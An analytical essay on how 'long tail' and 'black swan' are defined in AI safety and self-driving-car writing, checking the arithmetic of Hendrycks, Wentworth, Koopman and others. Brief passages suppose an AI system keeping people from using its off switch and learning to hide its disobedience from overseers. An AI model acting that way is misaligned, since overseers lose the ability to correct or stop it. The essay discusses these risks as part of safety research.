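Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and to develop a course there. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, by TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (forum names; 2022), describes two lectures on the subject. "Black Swans" covers "extreme, unprecedented events" and the long-tailed distributions that produce them, and "Black Swan Robustness" covers making models withstand such events.

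The second lecture relies largely on tests with unusual images. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, fog and similar distortions to ordinary ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who made it, call these strengths levels of "severity", which here means how badly the picture is distorted. They call the distortions "common corruptions", and fog and blur are indeed common. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an earlier model misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects.

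These tests are useful, since a model that fails in fog will probably fail in stranger conditions too. They measure the error rate and, like most image benchmarks, count every error as equally bad. A black swan in Taleb's sense must also have an extreme impact and come as a surprise, and a public test set cannot surprise researchers for long. TW123 and colleagues expect future systems to meet abnormal and highly impactful events "frequently", which makes sense for unusual inputs but hardly for once-in-a-century disasters.

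Later work defined the terms more clearly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a tail risk as a low-probability risk that "can carry large consequences". *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a university textbook by Hendrycks, defines tail events as both rare and high in impact. Under that definition, an unusual stop sign is not a tail event until someone shows that it does a lot of harm.

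The textbook example of a tail event concerns only size. In it, about a thousand events have a median impact of about 3 and a mean of about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean to about 14 and leaves the median unchanged. The new event is about a thousandth of the data but accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the total impact.

Most of the discussion that follows also concerns magnitude. Hendrycks contrasts long-tailed distributions with thin-tailed ones, including in the title of the book's online appendix on the subject, *App. D*. "Long" in the textbook therefore means what risk analysts call "fat". One example is music, where the top 1 per cent of artists earn about 77 per cent of the revenue.

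The older meaning reappears in Hendrycks's example of word frequency, which is listed as long-tailed alongside book sales and earthquake magnitude. Hendrycks explains that most words are rare while a few, such as "the", are extremely frequent. The extreme value is therefore "the", which machine learning researchers would place in the head. The textbook's definition, applied the same way to stop signs, would make the ordinary upright sign the extreme case because it is by far the most numerous. Tilted and hidden signs would be among the small values.

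Review questions on the textbook's website, under *Tail Events and Black Swans*, deal only with the magnitude of events. Students classify shark attacks and wildfires as thin-tailed or long-tailed. In the model answer, shark attacks are thin-tailed because a shark cannot usually attack many people at once, and wildfires are long-tailed because fire spreads from tree to tree. Shark attacks have the thinner tail in this exercise even though they are much rarer than wildfires.

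Hendrycks also separates black swans from other tail events by adding a third condition, that most people could not have predicted them. A large earthquake in California is a tail event but not a black swan, since people know that one will come. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited a planning document on earthquake-proofing buildings to support the claim that black swan events are inevitable, but such earthquakes are not black swans by the textbook's later definition.

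Rarity does matter for safety in one way, because it makes the probability of a loss hard to estimate. The textbook illustrates this with a bet. A player wins $15 with a probability of 99.9 per cent and loses $10,000 with a probability of 0.1 per cent, for an average gain of about $5. If the chance of losing is really 0.3 per cent, the average becomes a loss of about $15. A thousand rounds would include about one loss in the first case and three in the second, so even a long record may not show which bet the player has taken. That is a good reason for caution, but rarity doesn't make the loss any larger, and the player knows its size from the start.

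### The power of the system

Hendrycks defended the agenda in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. The reply also helps explain why the original page says so little about severity. To avoid putting off machine learning researchers, the authors had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. An appendix to the agenda does address severity, though. It places work on black swans and tail risks in the middle of three grades of importance, which covers problems where progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes. The newsletter provides the argument, missing from the agenda, that leads from unusual inputs to such a catastrophe.

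Hendrycks begins by arguing that safety is hard without high reliability, and that researchers still lacked a classifier that could reliably read unusual handwritten digits, although they had long since solved the ordinary ones in MNIST, a standard dataset. Hendrycks then argues that if an agent (a system that acts in pursuit of a goal) is unreliable, a novel or extreme event might cause it to "start heavily optimizing the wrong thing". If the agent is powerful enough, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

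The premise linking rare inputs to severe harm is that the more a system is able to do, the more harm it can do when it goes wrong on an unusual input. People can check this claim about severity by looking at the system's permissions, budget and connections to other systems.

Badly written digits offer a simple test of the premise. Suppose a model reads a strangely shaped 7 as a 1. On a school worksheet, a pupil loses a mark. On a cheque for $7,000, someone is $6,000 short. If the digit sets the pressure in a chemical plant, people could die. The input is equally rare and the mistake is the same in all three cases, and only the system's power over the outcome differs. The premise holds, but it links power to severity regardless of rarity, since a powerful system that misread an ordinary 7 would do just as much harm.

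Rare inputs matter to this argument because of testing, a step Hendrycks does not spell out. Developers find and fix failures on common inputs before they release a system. Suppose they test an agent on 100,000 tasks. A situation that arises once in 1,000 tasks will come up about 100 times, and they will almost certainly notice if the agent handles it badly. A situation that arises once in a million tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of not coming up. If users then give the agent a billion tasks, it will meet that situation about 1,000 times. The failures that remain after testing therefore tend to be on rare inputs, and the agent's power determines how much harm they do.

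Giving an agent more power raises only the maximum harm it can do. An agent with access to a company's bank account could empty it, but most of its mistakes might be as minor as a duplicate payment. Losses have a fat tail only if some mistakes use a large part of the agent's power. The agenda's discussion of "competent errors", in which a system skilfully carries out the wrong routine, gives a reason to expect such mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card and books one to the wrong city. A system that keeps pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that freezes in confusion, up to the limit of its abilities. Neither the agenda nor the reply estimates how often unusual inputs cause competent errors.

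The two parts of Hendrycks's defence are numerically related. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines, where a system that succeeds with probability p has −log10(1 − p) of them, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.99 per cent is four. If an agent with four nines had a spending limit of $1,000 and every failure wasted the full amount, the average loss would be 10 cents per task. Raising the limit to $1 million, a thousandfold increase in the agent's power, would raise the average loss to $100, and the agent would need three more nines, or seven in total, to bring it back to 10 cents.

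Even with seven nines, a single failure can cost $1 million. As Hendrycks notes in the textbook, nines of reliability measure the probability of an accident, not its severity. Lowering the spending limit reduces the severity. To limit exposure to the tail risks of AI, the textbook recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. This works even if nobody can predict which unusual input will cause the failure.

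Hendrycks and Mazeika treat existential risk as a special case because humanity could not recover from even one such failure, so no level of reliability is good enough. If catastrophes arrived at a constant average rate, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, would make the expected wait ten times longer. The case for reliability on rare inputs is strong for anyone who accepts that an AI system could have this much power. People who don't accept that premise disagree with Hendrycks about the power of future systems, and evidence about long tails would not settle that disagreement.

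### Black swans in formal definitions

Two later papers define black swans mathematically. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, begin with a list of examples much like the agenda's, including automated trading systems, the pandemic and self-driving cars in unforeseen road conditions. Their definition is stricter than the list. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step, with losses as negative rewards. An action taken in a given state is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

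- High risk: true reward − perceived reward < −C, where C is a large positive number.
- Rare: the true probability is above zero but below a small threshold, while people perceive it as zero.

The definition requires both severity and rarity, and people must misjudge both. Severity follows from the first condition. People in the model never perceive a loss as a gain, so the gap can exceed C only if the true loss also exceeds C.

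Suppose a crash at a hidden stop sign has a reward of −1,000, C is 500, and the crash is rare enough to meet the threshold. If the car's designers think such a crash is impossible and would have a reward of only −100, the gap is −900 and the crash counts as a black swan. If they know the reward would be −1,000, the gap is zero and the crash does not count, however rare and deadly it is. Mistaking one beetle for another never counts, because the true loss is zero.

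Lee and colleagues' argument requires neither fat tails nor unusual inputs. They assume that every reward lies between fixed limits, so no single loss can grow without bound. Their main example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, where, on their account, nothing changed over the last 72 hours except how investors perceived the bank. They also prove that, under certain conditions, more experience doesn't solve the problem. An agent that sees the world through the same distortions gets better at estimating the distorted world, but the gap between that world and the real one remains.

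Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, build on this work but drop the condition on rarity. They define the robustness gap as the difference in real-world results between the best plan and the plan that looks best to the agent. A black swan occurs when the gap is large. Taken literally, the formula also covers slow losses. If a delivery company overlooks a $10 toll on a route that its vans drive 100,000 times, it wastes up to $1 million without a rare event or a single bad day. Jin and Lee clearly mean something worse, since they call the event a catastrophic failure and describe an agent that reaches states with very large losses. Their definition is best read as requiring severity but not rarity.

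Their less formal descriptions of black swans vary. One footnote defines them as catastrophic events to which a system assigns near-zero probability "or insufficient negative cost", and another as rare, severe and unanticipated events. They also describe jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safety rules, as small-probability exploits. But once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it as often as they like.

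| Source | Term | Must be rare | Must be severe | Must be unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, appendix | long tail hazard | rare or severe | rare or severe | no |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | tail risk | yes | potentially | no |
| Hendrycks, textbook | tail event | yes | yes | no |
| Hendrycks, textbook | black swan | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | black swan | yes | yes | yes |
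| Jin and Lee | black swan | no | yes | yes |

Jin and Lee conclude that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They prove that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken view of that world that leads to a catastrophically bad plan. This shows that such mistakes are possible, but not that real developers will make them. The conclusion also depends on the world containing severe, low-probability outcomes, so, as in the agenda, something other than rarity must account for the severity.

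### Loose wording and faulty inference

Most of the problems on the agenda's page are loose wording. Calling both a tilted stop sign and a pandemic "long tail" events makes the page harder to follow, but its statements about the Flash Crash, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 would still be true without the phrase. The claim that unusual stop signs are extremely impactful is a more serious problem because it relies on a theory of fat-tailed losses that nobody has shown to apply to such signs. The clearest faulty inference is the argument about human-level robustness, which applies a standard from financial crises and pandemics to road signs.

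With Hendrycks's reply, the argument holds for powerful agents but not for stop signs. The reply also makes the agenda's proposed interactive environments look more useful than its tests with unusual images. The image tests can show where a model is likely to fail, but their results don't depend on how much power the model has. In the environments that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, random shocks have irreversible effects and a system's outputs feed back into its surroundings. Researchers could give an agent more or less power in such an environment and measure how much damage the same unusual event leads to.

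## The fire insurer argument about alignment

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the obvious response to Hendrycks's argument, testing more to find and fix the rare failures, cannot work when problems have a long tail. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wentworth uses the examples of a fire insurer and a self-driving car, and concludes from both: "Long tails cannot be handled by iterative feedback and improvement." Iterative improvement here means fixing problems as they come up.

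The insurer example is about severity, because the insurer's problem is a few enormous claims. The car faces many different problems, each rare and none enormous. Each example therefore needs a separate check of whether the moral follows.

### The value of the last few per cent

Wentworth had already used the car example in an earlier post on the value of the long tail. In that post, the car drives safely on 99 trips out of 100 and needs a person to prevent an accident on the other one. Nobody knows in advance which trip that will be, so somebody has to sit behind the wheel every time. Wentworth guesses that such a car is worth less than 10 per cent as much as one that needs no driver, and perhaps less than 1 per cent.

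The idea came partly from a job at a mortgage startup. The company found that it could automate about 90 per cent of the conditions for approving a loan, weighted by how often each came up. But most loans had something odd about them, such as income from alimony, an unfinished roof repair or a former spouse on the title. If a loan has 20 conditions and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being routine, only 12 per cent of loans can be processed without human involvement. None of these oddities does much damage, but they matter because nearly every customer has one.

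Wentworth then applied the idea to alignment in an exchange with Rohin Shah, who created the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah suggested making AI systems act slowly and reversibly, which might eliminate about 95 per cent of the problems. Wentworth expected the other 5 per cent to account for most of the risk, and wrote the insurer post largely to explain why.

### What the insurer pays

The insurer takes in $2.5 million a month. About once a year, it has $5 million in claims in a month, and about once a decade, $25 million. In general, it sees claims of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months, which works out to about 11 months for $5 million and 125 months, or a little over ten years, for $25 million. Wentworth says the company's expected profit in a random month is "negative infinity".

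That answer depends on what the formula means. On the more natural reading, it gives the chance that a month's claims exceed a certain size:

chance of claims above N million dollars = N^(−1.5)

If every month brings at least $1 million in claims, monthly claims follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5. The mean is 1.5 / (1.5 − 1) = 3, or $3 million a month. The company loses half a million dollars a month on average and will eventually go broke, as Wentworth says, but its expected loss is finite.

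Wentworth's mathematical note instead uses the exponent for the probability density, which is the probability per extra dollar of claims at a given size. If the density is proportional to 1/x^k, with k above 1 and no higher than 2, the total probability is finite but the mean is infinite. This is correct, and setting k to 1.5 gives the infinite loss. But the density exponent is one higher than the tail exponent, so the tail exponent is then only 0.5. On the first reading, 1.5 is the tail exponent, so k is 2.5, which is outside the note's range.

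The table compares the two readings. In the rows with a cap, a month with claims above $10 billion costs exactly $10 billion. In the last row, the company has prevented every claim of up to $25 million, and the months when those claims would have occurred cost nothing.

| | N^(−1.5) as chance of exceeding N | N^(−1.5) as density |
|---|---|---|
| Median month | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| Months above $5 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2.2 |
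| Months above $25 million | 1 in 125 | 1 in 5 |
| Mean, no cap | $3 million | infinite |
| Mean, $10 billion cap | $2.98 million | $199 million |
| Mean, capped, after prevention | $0.58 million | $195 million |

The density reading doesn't fit the story. It implies that the once-a-decade claim comes in one month out of five and that claims in the median month exceed the company's earnings, although Wentworth says that claims are low in most months. For the mean to be infinite on the first reading, claims above N million dollars would have to come at least once every N months, or about every two years for claims above $25 million.

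In the second part of the insurer example, the company finds a way after each big fire to prevent that kind of fire from happening again. The $5 million claims disappear within a few years and the $25 million claims within a few decades. By then the company has eliminated 95 per cent of the fires, but Wentworth's answer is still minus infinity because the largest fires were always the problem.

On the first reading, however, prevention works well. Even without a cap, eliminating all claims of up to $25 million lowers the mean from $3 million to $0.6 million and turns the monthly loss of $0.5 million into a profit of $1.9 million. Eliminating only the smallest 95 per cent of claims would still lower the mean to $1.1 million. Fixing problems as they come up therefore removes most of the expected loss, although Wentworth chose this schedule to show that it couldn't.

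The moral can be right for other schedules. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent a above 1, preventing every loss up to N leaves this share of the expected loss:

share left = N^(−(a − 1))

When N is 25, the share of expected loss that remains after prevention is 4 per cent for an exponent of 2, 20 per cent for 1.5 and 72 per cent for 1.1. At 1 or below, as in Newman's estimate for wars, the mean loss is infinite with or without prevention. Anyone who applies the insurer's conclusion to another kind of harm therefore needs a fairly good estimate of the exponent, since prevention removes about a quarter of the expected loss at 1.1 but four fifths at 1.5.

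Wentworth adds that prevention may make things worse, because the medium-sized fires were warnings. One commenter asked why preventing small fires should hide the danger of an unrelated supervolcano. This is a good objection, because Wentworth assumes that fires of different sizes tend to have different causes. The medium-sized claims would still have helped an actuary estimate how quickly the tail falls off, though the company could use its old records for that.

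### A cap on claims

The same commenter pointed out that an insurer's liability has a hard limit, reached when every customer claims the full value of their policy. Claims can follow a power law at every observed size and then stop at the limit, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from small losses to enormous ones.

Another commenter put the limit at $10 billion, for a fire that burned down every building the company covers. On Wentworth's schedule that happens once in a million months, or about 83,000 years. The commenter concluded that this limit makes the company profitable. The cap removes the infinity, but the conclusion is wrong on both readings. On the first, the cap saves the company only $20,000 a month, and it still loses $480,000. On the second, the mean is $199 million, or $100 million if claims above $10 billion never occur. To break even on the first reading, the company would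 need to cap claims at $16 million a month.

Caps of roughly that size exist in cyber reinsurance. Insurers pass on part of their cyber risk through quota shares, in which a reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and losses. The reinsurer Gen Re reported in August 2026 that many of these contracts limit the reinsurer's losses to around 300 per cent of the premiums it receives, and that few go above 400 per cent. If the fire insurer could limit each month's claims to three times its revenue, or $7.5 million, its mean monthly claims would be $2.27 million on the first reading and it would make a small profit. On the density reading, the mean would be about $4.5 million and the insurer would still fail.

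A limit on liability leaves the remaining loss with the customers, another insurer or the government, but doesn't reduce the fire damage. Wentworth accepts that a real insurer could survive this way. This offers little reassurance to someone worried about the harm an AI system does to the world. A physical limit on the damage would help, such as the firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's forest.

### A trillion places for a fault

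The second half of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* no longer uses the power law. In its example, a team drives its car around and fixes each problem that comes up. The team fixes the easy problems first, and those that remain come from interactions among half a dozen subsystems. If the car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in a new way, Wentworth counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem can occur. If 30 per cent of the problems are of this kind, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one by one without noticeably reducing their number.

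A trillion is too high because it counts each set of six subsystems once for every order in which it can be listed, and includes lists that repeat a subsystem. There are about 1.19 billion different sets of six, which is 840 times fewer but still far more than anyone could examine individually, so the correction weakens the argument only slightly.

A more serious gap is that Wentworth counts the possible faults but doesn't say how often each one happens. A commenter replied that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Suppose that the car fails on 1 per cent of trips and that 30 per cent of those failures come from interactions, so that interactions cause failures on 0.3 per cent of trips. Over a billion trips, an unrepaired fleet would have 3 million such failures. Suppose also that engineers repair each combination the first time it fails, perfectly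 and without affecting any other combination. The risk that remains after the billion trips depends on how the failures were spread among the 1.19 billion combinations.

| Frequency of the i-th most common fault | Interaction failures left | Rate after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all | 99.7% | one trip in 334 |
| proportional to 1/i | 39% | one trip in 840 |
| proportional to 1/i² | 0.04% | one trip in 830,000 |

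If all the faults are equally common, Wentworth is right. The engineers can make up to 3 million repairs with almost no effect, because nearly every failure is one they have never seen before. If the frequencies follow the steepest of the three curves, the same procedure eliminates all but 1 in 2,500 failures. Every row has the same number of possible faults. Severity isn't part of the calculation, so the table would be the same whether each failure dented a bumper or killed a passenger.

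Wentworth offers no data on which row describes a real car. The commenter doubted that failures in a 99 per cent safe car involve six subsystems, and suggested they look more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth agreed about the cars of the time but took this as a sign of poor engineering. If one wrong label can cause a crash, the engineers haven't yet started on the long tail. Human drivers have a backup rule, "don't hit things", which works even when they can't tell what those things are.

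The backup rule could also help with the case in the first row. If it prevented 99 out of 100 accidents, whichever subsystems had caused them, the accident rate would fall from one trip in 334 to about one in 33,000, and nobody would have to list the combinations. Wentworth claims only that long tails need more general methods like this one, and mentions formal specifications, proofs of correctness and tests designed to break the system. The commenter also preferred solutions that generalise, but thought that engineers might still produce a superhuman driver by fixing one problem at a time.

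Iteration can fail for both the insurer and the car in the post. Whether it does depends, for the insurer, on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as losses grow and, for the car, on how evenly the failures are spread among the possible faults. Capping the damage from each event could save the insurer, but it would not make the car fail less often.

### Thresholds instead of power laws

Wentworth had guessed that people "basically never" produce highly reliable software by starting with something buggy and fixing problems until they stop. Shah's first objection was that the big technology companies build extremely complex software in just this way and earn a great deal from it. Wentworth agreed, but added that their products are full of bugs, and that lawsuits would have closed the companies years ago if even one in a hundred of those bugs had killed somebody.

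Shah then explained differently why rare cases are worth so much. A product often becomes valuable only when its failure rate drops below some threshold. Some failures are unacceptable, as with cars. Others are tolerable individually but too common across millions of users, and other developers cannot build on a component that keeps failing. As an illustration, Shah described a product that gets 1 per cent of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 50 per cent at 0.01 per cent and 99 per cent at 0.001 per cent. Wentworth said that this put the point better than the original post had.

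On this account, the value of rare cases does not depend on rare events of enormous size. Whether iteration works is also a practical question, and the answer can differ between industries. In the table of repairs, the teams in the middle and bottom rows both fixed problems as they came up. The middle row ends with a failure rate of about 0.12 per cent, close to the point where Shah's product has almost no market. The bottom row ends at about 0.0001 per cent, well beyond the point where the product has nearly all of its market.

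Another commenter doubted that a product's value always reflects its risk. Wentworth replied that regulation and liability law often connect the two by making a company pay for the harm its product does. But if nobody knows about a risk, or the law works badly, a product can reach the market long before it is safe.

### Stray mistakes and competent optimisation

Shah conceded that AI systems will probably go on making dumb mistakes, some of them bad enough to kill people. What Shah thought people could eliminate was the risk of an AI "very competently and intelligently optimizing against us" and causing an existential catastrophe, and that risk didn't look like a long tail problem. The argument has three steps:

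- Existential catastrophes are very hard to cause by mistake or by random exploration, so the cases that matter are those where an AI system is trying to cause one.
- To succeed, the system must generalise very well, since it has no past existential catastrophe to learn from.
- A system that generalises that well would also handle the long tail well, or would learn to as it met it.

The first step is about severity, and it requires a stronger assumption than Hendrycks's premise about powerful systems. According to Shah, even a powerful system will hardly ever do that much harm unless it is aiming to. Shah gives a practical reason for this distinction in the Alignment Newsletter. If the danger came only from misunderstood instructions, Shah would prefer an undo button or an off switch as the defence. These fail against a system that is optimising for something, because it may have a reason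 to keep people from using them.

Wentworth disputed the first step in the earlier exchange. An AI with no goal of its own could still be dangerous, as a nuclear weapon is, if it could make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone could stop them. A misunderstood instruction would then be enough to cause serious harm. Shah's position is more plausible for a system whose operators have time to react than for one connected to a missile launcher or a laboratory that makes viruses.

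Shah volunteered the main objection to the third step, which is that a system's abilities might generalise well but its motives badly, making it extremely competent at the wrong thing. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right objection and gave an extreme case. With unlimited data and computing power, an AI could predict the world down to its smallest particles, but people would still have to tell it what they want, and there would be a long tail of cases where the instructions come out wrong. Shah strongly agreed that this was a good reason to work on alignment, but didn't think it showed that things would probably go badly. Neither did Wentworth, who put the chance that advanced AI turns out aligned by default at 20 per cent or more.

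### Bounded problems and the existential exception

In the same thread, Wentworth backed away from much of what the insurer example seemed to show. Because the size of events is bounded, Wentworth wrote, real long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events rather than from black swans. Each event has "significant but bounded consequences", and their total frequency makes them a problem. The car and the mortgages fit this description. Wentworth listed existential risk as the most notable exception, where the size of a single rare event matters. A single event also mattered to the owners of Knight Capital, a trading firm mentioned in the thread, which one software error ruined in 45 minutes.

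The exception doesn't depend on the insurer's power law. Suppose an AI system can fail in only two ways, by doing a million dollars of damage or by killing everyone. Losses then have no smooth tail and no exponent to estimate. Fixing problems as they come up still doesn't work for the second kind of failure, because nobody would be left to fix them, whereas the insurer could learn from its $25 million fire.

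How much iteration helps prevent the fatal failure depends on whether that failure shares causes with the minor ones. Wentworth's insurer assumes that it mostly doesn't, since preventing the once-a-year fires "doesn't really stop" the larger ones. This is doubtful for actual fires, because a large fire usually begins as a small one, and a sprinkler that puts out a burning wastebasket may save the whole street. In AI, a fix for a system that quietly ignores minor instructions might also make it less likely to ignore an order to shut down. Or the fix might only teach the system to hide its disobedience better, which would remove the small failures from view and make the large one harder to predict.

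Wentworth's later essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes a narrower case. Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and fix them one after another. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore generally those where this process breaks down, so research to reduce existential risk should concentrate on them. This advice holds even if iteration is likely to succeed, because it concerns where extra work would do the most good. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to the essay, starts from an AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training and asks whether careful iteration could make it accept correction everywhere. The difficulty is again a rare input, the first situation unlike the training data.

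## Self-driving cars and the supply of unfamiliar situations

Wentworth's car example has a trillion places for a fault but no figures for how often each one causes trouble. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gave such figures in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. They are invented round numbers, but they show when road testing stops helping. Koopman calls this limit a "heavy tail ceiling", referring to a long tail of inputs.

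### A billion test miles

Koopman first works out how far a car would have to drive on the road to show that it meets a safety target. If the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, the test should cover 300 million to a billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. A car that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a critical mishap, so a clean record over that distance is fairly good evidence that a car meets the target.

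Koopman then imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One car's surprises come in 100 kinds and the other's in 100,000. Engineers drive each car for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see. The last row of the table extends Koopman's arithmetic.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
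| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | all, about 10 times each | about 1 per cent |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | no limit, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |
| Testing needed to reach one surprise per 100 million miles | 460 million miles | 460 billion miles |

With 100,000 kinds of unfamiliar situation, the engineers make about a thousand repairs and the car improves by 1 per cent. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the abstract of a position paper on the same idea, concludes that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never make a car acceptably safe.

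The two tests produce the same number of surprises, so the engineers can't tell from the count alone which car they have. They can tell from how often the surprises repeat an earlier kind. If they postpone all repairs, about 37 of the first 100 surprises will be repeats when there are 100 kinds, but probably none will be when there are 100,000.

To count repeats, we must decide which situations are of the same kind, and that depends on how many situations one fix covers. Koopman's team found a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Adding such people to the data might improve detection of people in raincoats, work vests and much else. If every fix covered 100 of the 100,000 kinds, there would in effect be 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. The billion-mile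 test would then find 63 per cent of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles.

Koopman doesn't claim to know which car is closer to reality, and the slide that applies the idea to real roads is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". Within each example, every kind of situation is equally common, so the ceiling depends on the number of kinds relative to the miles available for testing, not on a power law or any other special curve.

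As with Wentworth's faults, the calculation doesn't include severity. Koopman calls all the surprises "unsafe", and the example doesn't treat the rarer kinds as more harmful.

### Why the failures arrive steadily

Because each kind of surprise is so rare, one might expect long quiet periods and then a disaster. The surprises actually arrive at a steady average rate. Suppose that kind i occurs λ_i times per mile on average, independently of the other kinds and of what happened on earlier miles. Divide the road into very short steps of length d. The chance of meeting kind i in one step is λ_i × d, and the chance of meeting any kind is

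(λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3 + …) × d

apart from a negligible correction for meeting two at once. The individual rates matter only through their sum, Λ. Over m miles, the number of surprises therefore follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events:

chance of exactly n surprises = e^(−Λm) × (Λm)^n / n!

The number of surprises has a mean of Λm and a standard deviation equal to the square root of Λm. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year and meets an average of one surprise per million miles will have about 100 surprises a year, with a standard deviation of 10. This is true whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000, and for any mixture of common and rare kinds. The total falls between 80 and 120 in about 95 years out of 100, and exceeds 150 in about one year in 800,000.

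For the fleet with 100,000 kinds, this means about two failures a week, nearly all of a kind nobody has seen before. Each failure looks like a freak event, but the number per year is quite predictable.

Crash counts can be small enough to vary substantially by chance from year to year. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's medallion taxis as a model fleet. The city's 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had 7 critical crashes in 2015. If the true average is 7 a year and crashes follow a Poisson distribution, about 94 per cent of years would have between 3 and 12.

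The count stays steady only if the events are independent and their rates don't change. A storm or a bad software update could raise the rates for every car at once, and a power cut can make many cars fail together.

The harm per failure can still vary. The average yearly harm is the expected number of failures times the average harm per failure, and the variance of the yearly total is the expected number of failures times the average squared harm per failure. If the harm from any one failure is capped, the yearly total cannot exceed that cap times the number of failures. The probability of a very large Poisson count falls faster than exponentially, so the total also has a thin tail.

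An invented comparison shows how much the limit matters. Two fleets each average 100 failures a year and 6 units of harm per failure, or 600 units a year. In the first fleet, 90% of failures do no harm and the rest do 60 units each. Its yearly total exceeds 1,080 units in fewer than one year in 100. In the second, harm per failure follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.2. In one year in 100, a single failure in that fleet does more than 2,150 units of harm, over three times its average for a whole year. The two fleets can meet the same rare situations equally often, because the fat tail comes entirely from the assumption about severity.

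### The curse of rarity

Koopman assumes that surprises are unsafe. Liu and Feng make a similar assumption in their work on the "curse of rarity", which they present as a more precise account of what the industry calls the long-tail challenge. In their 2022 preprint, they complain that nobody has rigorously defined the challenge or analyzed its properties. In the version published in *Nature Communications*, they say more bluntly that people often use the catchphrase "in a handwaving manner".

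Liu and Feng also say in the published version that the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, is "not essential to the issue at hand". Their main point is that safety-critical events are rare in an environment with a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people.

Their mathematics concerns training. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a share p of the data is safety-critical and that the rest adds noise but, on average, no useful signal. If the noise is about as strong in ordinary data as in critical data, then

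variance using all samples ≥ (1 / p) × variance counting only the critical ones

When one sample in a million is critical, ordinary driving makes the estimate at least a million times noisier. With batches of 1,000 samples, only about one batch in 1,000 will include a critical sample. A safer car makes the problem worse because it produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from.

This result doesn't measure damage. Its critical events are those that carry the training signal, and they are treated as dangerous because Liu and Feng call them "safety-critical". The preprint describes the long-tail challenge as handling "seemingly endless low-probability safety-critical driving scenarios", which makes both rarity and danger part of the definition. Liu and Feng stipulate both properties rather than infer one from the other. But the definition excludes rare, harmless events, such as a hot-air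 balloon drifting past the road, so it cannot show that rare events tend to be dangerous.

Safety-critical events are also outcomes, whereas a long tail of inputs consists of situations. In a University of Michigan (2023) article, Liu describes these events as "the accidents, or the near misses". The label covers a wide range of severity, from near misses that do no harm to accidents that may kill someone. Grouping them makes sense in the preprint, because a car that learns only from crashes gets no examples of avoiding one.

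Liu and Feng do offer one mechanism that connects rarity to harm. If a car misidentifies an object in a single video frame, little happens, but if it does so in several frames in a row, it may hit something. If errors were independent and affected one frame in 100, three given frames in a row would all be wrong only one time in a million. Real errors are less independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, but a run of errors is still rarer than a single error. This mechanism explains how harm can rise from nothing to a crash, but not why it would keep growing beyond that.

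Simulation and test tracks can make dangerous moments more common. The University of Michigan article reports that virtual vehicles trained to produce such moments can speed up testing by thousands of times. A thousandfold speedup would reduce the 460 billion miles in the table to 460 million. Koopman argues that simulations and closed courses test only what somebody has thought of. The Michigan method should therefore help most with familiar dangers, such as another driver cutting in too closely, and least with the surprises Koopman describes.

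### Rare or extreme

Koopman returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Koopman writes that in general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs in an extreme situation. People who work on self-driving cars use the term for a rare or unusual situation, "with some confusion" about whether it must also be extreme. Companies benefit from this confusion when they dismiss an embarrassing incident as an edge case, implying that a rare situation cannot be serious.

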